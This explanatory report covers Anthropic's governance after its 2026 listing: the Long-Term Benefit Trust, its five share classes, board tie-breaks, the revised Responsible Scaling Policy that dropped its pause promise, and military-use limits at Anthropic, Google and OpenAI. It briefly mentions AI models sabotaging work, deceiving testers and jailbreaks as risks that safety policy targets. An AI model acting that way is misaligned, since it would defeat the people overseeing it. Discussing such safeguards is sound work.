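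If Kingston was right, the majority that was supposed to be independent of management included the company's president. But loops, who had read a later version of the charter, placed her in a seat elected by ordinary stockholders, so Liddell is more likely to be the majority's fourth member. Anthropic could have settled the question in its February announcement but did not.

The majority lasted 38 days. Kreps resigned on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders.

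### From AI safety to central banking

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, was one of the trust's first five members. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl, who ran the anti-poverty charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Robinson's charity supports effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI.

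Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains a trustee. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

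The new trustees are well qualified to judge some of AI's effects. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trust probably represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but loss of control over AI less well. He did note that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

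A former Federal Reserve chairman has little to gain by pleasing Anthropic, and newspapers would cover his resignation. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, so he is used to assessing unfamiliar technical evidence. But neither has Christiano's experience studying how AI systems might deceive their testers, so they will probably rely more on Anthropic's researchers to tell them what is dangerous.

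Cuéllar's move creates a different problem. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes to work there has one. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company while he was a trustee, but it would be easier to be sure if trustees had to wait a few years before taking a job there.

None of the directors who are known or thought to have been chosen by the trust is an AI safety researcher either. Narasimhan does have relevant experience, because he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies must satisfy regulators that a product is safe before they sell it. He and Liddell sat on the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

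### Five kinds of shares

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, an offering worth $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) reported that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares privately. That brought the total to $119.5 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after expenses and payments to existing stockholders who sold shares, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

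Selling this much stock often gives outsiders more control of a company. Anthropic avoided that by dividing its stock into five classes, which it describes in its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all of them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
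| F | One share, held by the founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Four of the seven board seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share always has 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic sells. The general vote decides stockholder resolutions and the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. The founders' company belongs to Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not an owner, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

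The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

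Anthropic's earlier investors lost their guaranteed board seat when the company listed. In 2023 the company had said the seat would ensure that the board heard their views "into the future". It is now filled by the general vote, so the founders can keep or replace Razavi, who holds the seat, without asking those investors.

Founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 tech companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's prospectus describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a kind of claim founders often make about themselves. But the Class F share does protect against the takeover that Hart and Zingales described, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would still lose the general vote.

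The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of Anthropic's seven founders at the company. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so a hostile investor couldn't replace the whole board at once.

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the structure "novel" and warns that buyers of Class A stock generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought the shares anyway, so unusual safeguards did not stop Anthropic from raising huge sums, at least while its business was growing quickly.

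Anthropic also put about 5% of its stock, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Kahn, the fund will give money to charities and may support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lost their jobs to it. The fund is separate from the trust, and its Class N shares carry no votes.

### What one empty seat does

On a full board, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. But on October 7, when loops described the charter, the trust still had not replaced Kreps, leaving the board split three to three. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest, which effectively gave him a second vote.

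With one seat empty, the trust's three directors can neither force a decision nor block one unless one of the other three joins them, because Amodei has the casting vote. If they moved to delay a new model and the other three wanted to release it, the vote would tie and Amodei's casting vote would defeat the motion. If management needed the board's approval for a risky contract, a tie would normally block it, but Amodei's casting vote would let it through.

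It is unclear whether the listing changed the tie-breaking rule. The trust kept its right to four seats, but Zinner reports that one of them needs an additional approval and does not say whose. If the founders or management have to approve that director, the trust controls only three seats outright. Anthropic is not known to have announced a replacement for Kreps by early December. The vacancy Zinner describes is among the trustees, not the directors. If Kreps's board seat is still empty and the old rule still applies, the trust has the right to a majority of seats but loses every tied vote.

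The trust could fix this by filling the vacant seat, provided it can get any approval it needs. loops wrote, "I think the LTBT should really get on filling that vacant seat!"

Directors don't have to vote in blocs. The trust can't tell its appointees what to do, and they owe their duties to the company, so Razavi might side with Hastings, or Liddell with Amodei. Even with a full board, the trust's margin is thin, because the founders could win if one of the trust's four directors agreed with them. The trust could remove that director, but probably only after the decision.

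### Who can change or abolish the trust?

Under the 2023 design, the trustees and stockholders could agree to change the trust. The trustees and the board could also do so until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees, and the required supermajority would grow as the trust became more powerful.

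Critics focused on the stockholders' power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another forum post, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, since the size of the supermajority and the other details were secret. Anthropic had said in 2023 that the trust was an experiment, that people rarely get such things right the first time, and that the company needed a way to correct it.

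Fried and Reiter see this "kill switch" as an advantage. Fortune reports that in their paper they consider Anthropic's structure a better model than OpenAI's. They worry that trustees could damage a company needlessly, as they think Ben & Jerry's independent directors did, while the critics worry that stockholders about to get rich from a dangerous model could remove the trustees. Needless damage by trustees can cost investors billions, but if the founders' fears about AI are right, removing the trustees at the wrong time could do far greater harm that can't be undone.

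By October 2026, the charter gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. From this, loops reasoned that any power to abolish the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The trust also appeared to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might require it to choose directors in a particular way.

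On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which cover "specified protections", according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If Mowshowitz is right, Dario Amodei and his co-founders can't abolish the trust by themselves, even though they hold a majority of the general vote.

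This could matter a lot in a crisis like OpenAI's. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had no vote, so they got Altman back by threatening to leave. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, his co-founders and employees might be able to overrule the trust lawfully and keep working. Anthropic's staff may also own shares that would lose value in a dispute, the problem described in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. But some of them joined because of the company's promises about safety, and they could refuse to help the founders weaken the trust.

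The trust's rules were still largely secret days before Anthropic published the prospectus, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since published the full trust agreement or the voting agreement. If it has not, outsiders have to rely on the company's description of the safeguard.

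### What can the trust stop?

Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions as well as fill board seats, but the powers described publicly are narrower. Before the listing, the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The trust could then try to stop them through its directors. It could also refuse to let anyone convert its Class T share.

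According to Popular AI, the prospectus explicitly says that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise Anthropic's leaders and have a role in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published policy on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has an express veto over model releases, but no published rule is known to give one to the trust or its directors. A board can in principle overrule its chief executive on almost anything, but only if someone calls a vote in time.

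The trust's goal also leaves much room for interpretation. Shah says its role is to appoint directors who will ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" its commitment to stockholders and its mission. Under that standard, one sensible director could want to delay a model because it might help terrorists, while another could want to sell the same model to pay for safety research. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter, at least on paper, because its directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests.

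Anthropic replies that money and safety rarely conflict. It also expects directors to take balancing the two seriously because a majority answer to the trust as well as to stockholders. That expectation depends on the trustees being willing to remove a director.

The founders have had some influence over who the trustees are. The company's board, rather than the founders personally, appointed the first group, and those trustees and their successors chose the rest. The trustees must now give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of new appointments. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to run such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board seats. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. A founder therefore gets advance notice of appointments to the body that is supposed to oversee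 the founders, though she is not known to have a veto. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plans.

The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public record of it overruling management, delaying a model, stopping a deal or removing anyone. The trustees may have changed decisions through private advice, and managers may have dropped plans that they expected the trustees to dislike. OpenAI's nonprofit has a somewhat better record of intervening, given the two delays that Zico Kolter described in court. Nobody at Anthropic has publicly described anything similar.

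### Amazon, Google and the computing bill

According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares. Neither company's shares carry a general vote. But both sell computing power to Anthropic, and five of the seven companies in the private sale supply it with chips or computing power, directly or through partners.

Some of these companies also lend or promise money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Such targets give Anthropic a reason to keep selling when its directors might prefer to wait. In the listing, Google paid about $10 billion for new Anthropic shares, and its remaining conditional financing fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. This reduced the problem a little, because Anthropic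 got half of that money without having to meet the conditions. Zinner adds that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand before the listing. With the $117 billion from the share sales, it has more than three times that $70.7 billion. The directors could therefore afford to hold back a model for several months. They would find it much harder to stop for years, because the payments would keep falling due.

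## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and kept only narrower commitments to delay, which depend on what its rivals do. In November 2026, it announced that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The old policy would probably have required a pause at about that point, unless Anthropic could protect its models from the world's most capable hackers.

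### How the first policy worked

The RSP began as a set of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it replaced them. If a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have stricter protections in place. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Each level included protections against both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would need.

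Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its protections fell short of the required level (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Suppose tests showed that a half-trained model could guide a biology student through making a pathogen. Anthropic could not release the model without a reliable way to stop customers from getting that help. If thieves could easily copy the weights, it might have to stop training too.

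Anthropic ran the tests itself, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and judged its own protections. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and its policy page still lists them (Anthropic, 2026). It responded by tracking compliance better and by relaxing the rules, for instance by allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three.

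### Level 3 protections

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer make a good case that the model would give little help to novices trying to make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the fullest account of the work involved. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the later rewrite of the policy, and is married to Daniela Amodei. He describes how Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Engineers had to fit them into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, decided who should be exempt, and got the companies that resell Claude to run the same checks.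 Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's protections) without something like the RSP, but he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Anthropic also limited how quickly data could leave its systems, so that stealing the model weights would take longer. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many duller security improvements.

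The policy took up Anthropic's staff time and computing and frustrated some customers. It did not make the company pause, and Anthropic later described the burden as reasonable.

Anthropic had also changed the rules shortly before it had to meet them. On March 31, 2025, it dropped a promise to write the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. On May 14, eight days before activating ASL-3, it narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders, including a skilled engineer acting alone to steal the model weights.

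Anthropic argued that terrorists were more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal one, and that few employees could manage such a theft. That is plausible, but it was just as true when Anthropic wrote the stricter standard, which suggests the approaching deadline prompted the change. Mowshowitz complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about the goal, and some thought ASL-3 security had to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights. He considers that unrealistic in the time they had.

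### What version 3.0 replaced

The old policy committed Anthropic to keep its own models' risks acceptably low whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarises the plans and recommendations as they stand in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

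| If AI can... | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments | Show the same for well-funded groups, including any that try to steal the model |
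| Sabotage important work where people rely on it heavily | Describe the risk and its monitoring in public reports | Show that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
| Do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test the models' motives and publish the findings | Show that neither hostile states nor the company's own staff, including its chief executive, could use the AI to cause a catastrophe |

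Before February 2026, Anthropic had to achieve something like the right-hand column or stop. Now it has to do only what is in the middle column. These duties still matter, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 protections regardless of what its competitors do. But for the most powerful models, Anthropic mostly promises to work on the problem and report its progress.

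Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades itself. One goal was to become as good at finding jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached that goal on October 6, almost three months early. The goal was meaningful, since the company had been only moderately confident of reaching it when it set it. Missing it would have embarrassed the company but would not have delayed any model.

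Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally, and explains whether Anthropic thinks their benefits justify their risks. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete private version and can't have a financial interest in the company.

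Anthropic arranged such reviews before it had to. One came from METR, the evaluation group that also investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The first policy had no comparable outside check, but a bad review does not oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

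### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to the new policy keeps two duties to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's protections are worse than theirs. If just one competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but does not commit to delaying.

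Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months away from such a model. One rival publishes convincing evidence that its model is safe, and the other publishes nothing. Neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks evidence that all its competitors are careful. It may therefore go ahead in a close race against a careless company, the situation in which its founders most feared a disaster.

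In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It was always free to do that, so the addition creates no new duty.

### The board and the trust

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust therefore has no veto over amendments. When the board approved version 3.0, the trust had also not yet appointed the board majority it was entitled to. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved that version only "very recently" before the announcement. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since at least January 2025.

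The trust has more say over Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve them, then share them with the board and the trust. But if they decide to go ahead largely because rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This comes close to giving the trust a veto in the most worrying cases. Management decides whether that argument played a major role, though, and the board could remove the rule after consulting the trust.

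Since April 29, 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval of the reviewers.

### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had made a similar case for building frontier models. It also argued that by pausing alone it would lose its ability to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. Karnofsky wrote that some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

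He may well be right about those companies. But the argument works at almost any level of danger, as long as one competitor is reckless.

The higher safety levels were also very hard to reach. Staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the strongest such security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could get close to that standard within two years only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

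Anthropic also had trouble measuring the risks. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. On February 10, two weeks before it replaced the policy, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like.

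Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because a different answer could have forced Anthropic to pause, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions so far. That pressure is one of the best arguments for the change, since people assess risk more honestly when the result can't force their company to pause. It is also a good argument for keeping the pause and having outsiders assess the systems, but Anthropic wrote that no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews existed.

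Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous thresholds. California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, but the US federal government had shown little interest. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was partly to blame, because Dario Amodei had rarely told the public how urgent the situation was.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

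Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained online that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

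Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, accused Anthropic of using the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted stricter rules. Thomas agreed that the promise had played some part in recruitment but disputed that it had made regulation less likely. He said Anthropic's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

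Anthropic's defenders reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Hubinger said he had only explained the policy's limits and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, wrote that he never thought such policies should make careful companies stop while others continued. He wants people to judge the changes on their merits, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

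The second version had an escape clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without proper protections and posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. But Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without protections, "has not yet arisen", so it did not use this exception. It rewrote the rule instead, and it can now reach the thresholds before any other developer does.

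Anthropic was entitled to withdraw the promise, and it did so openly. But its staff had encouraged people to rely on it, and the company withdrew it before keeping it required a major sacrifice. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should face consequences for breaking its word. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting the change early and says he will publicly concede that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at a real sacrifice.

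Chris Painter of METR liked the new public reports, but he worried that without a fixed point at which Anthropic must stop, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

### The older promise about the frontier

Some people also believe that Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier, meaning not to release models more capable than anyone else's. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". Mowshowitz had the same impression. He argues that Anthropic must have known people were relying on that impression when they chose jobs and decided whether to support the company, and that it did nothing to correct them. He thinks Claude was clearly at the frontier by early 2026.

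Anthropic's public statements were weaker than that. In a 2023 essay about its approach to safety, it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. That promise covers only publishing, so a company can keep it while selling the best model in the world. Habryka, who believes Anthropic made the stronger promise, says the evidence for it is mostly private. Nobody has published a contract or an investor document that contains it.

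Thomas confirms that talk of not pushing the frontier helped Anthropic recruit, and thinks it mattered considerably more than the RSP did. So there is good evidence that employees gave people the impression Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, and that the company benefited, but not that it formally promised this to investors or anyone else.

Dario Amodei now defends being in front, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull the others towards better safety practices. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

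### Anthropic reaches the threshold

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In May it changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model now has to be able to replace a scarce expert, not just give significant help, but the weapon only has to threaten harm on the scale of COVID-19 instead of far beyond it. In July the company stopped giving complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. The July version was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

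Anthropic had the most trouble with the automated-research threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year's progress equals the gain from a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, which equals the gain from an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic added that progress must also seem likely to accelerate further. AI tools that merely kept progress from slowing would not count.

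In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

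On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

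The current policy does not require Anthropic to pause as a result, but it does require the company to carry out the plans in the bottom row of the table. The duty to delay when it is in the lead applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which seems unlikely with OpenAI and Google so close. It is also unclear whether outside review is now compulsory, because that rule applies to particular models and Anthropic has not named one that crosses the threshold. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

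In February, Karnofsky had written that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the old policy's highest thresholds within two years. One of those thresholds was also a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and less than nine months later Anthropic announced that it had met the new policy's version. The wording differs, so the old policy might not have applied on the same day, but Anthropic gave up the promise to pause shortly before it was likely to apply.

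### Models it held back in 2026

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. The best-known example from 2026 is its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected companies and other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic presumably lost sales, though it also got much attention for its most powerful product.

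Later in the year, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced measures to stop people from using Claude to find new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. Few customers need that ability, so this restriction probably cost the company much less than holding back Mythos Preview.

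Anthropic made both decisions while the new RSP was in force, but none of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking or codebreaking. The company could therefore have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking the RSP's rules on those thresholds. It continued to train more capable models while it withheld Mythos Preview.

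## Which limits on military use have held?

In 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its bans on using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and it lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI had withdrawn its general ban on military use in 2024, and Google had withdrawn its public pledge against weapons and surveillance work in 2025. Both now supply the Pentagon under contracts that they say contain safeguards against the uses Anthropic refused.

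### Google's pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised to keep the lab's technology out of military use. The promise did not cover the rest of Google, which in 2017 began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, some resigned, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract.

Pichai then published AI Principles in which Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The pledge covered the whole company but allowed much of what the DeepMind promise had ruled out. The difference mattered more after the 2023 merger tied DeepMind to Google's products. In May 2024, about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking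 the company to end its military contracts and set up a new body to keep their technology away from military users. Google is not known to have created such a body.

In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, which it could do without anyone's consent. Hassabis, who had sought the 2014 ban, explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, another senior executive, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Hassabis may sincerely have changed his mind, but he also no longer ran a separate laboratory whose technology he could withhold.

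In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, although hundreds of employees had urged Pichai to refuse. According to press reports, the agreement allows use for any lawful government purpose. It reportedly describes the AI as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google says it remains committed to both limits, but the agreement reportedly gives it no veto over lawful operations.

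Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the agreement. Staff protests had led Google to leave Project Maven eight years earlier, but this time the agreement went ahead.

### OpenAI's contract

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, and that it was already helping the Pentagon's research agency with cybersecurity. OpenAI could have kept the military ban and made exceptions for the many harmless uses it covered, such as an army hospital's paperwork.

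OpenAI announced a deal for classified work on February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions about people. The contract wording it published was less firm. It let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, even if they are later relaxed.

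Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The ban was a real improvement, though how much it prohibits depends heavily on what counts as intentional. It is unclear whether the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract.

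In an internal memo that soon leaked, Dario Amodei called the protections at OpenAI, a rival, "safety theater". He apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), saying he had written the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business. OpenAI's arrangement may be stronger than Anthropic's was in one respect, because OpenAI might be able to notice or block a forbidden use, and Anthropic could not do either. OpenAI says it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and has security-cleared staff involved.

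### What Anthropic sold and what it refused

Anthropic accepted defence work, and American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin of the United States District Court, Northern District of California, set out these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's later lawsuit.

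By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for commercial customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it would have had to learn of any violation from someone else. It also could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. Critics of the Google and OpenAI contracts complain that outsiders can't check whether the military follows the terms, and in Anthropic's case the company itself couldn't check.

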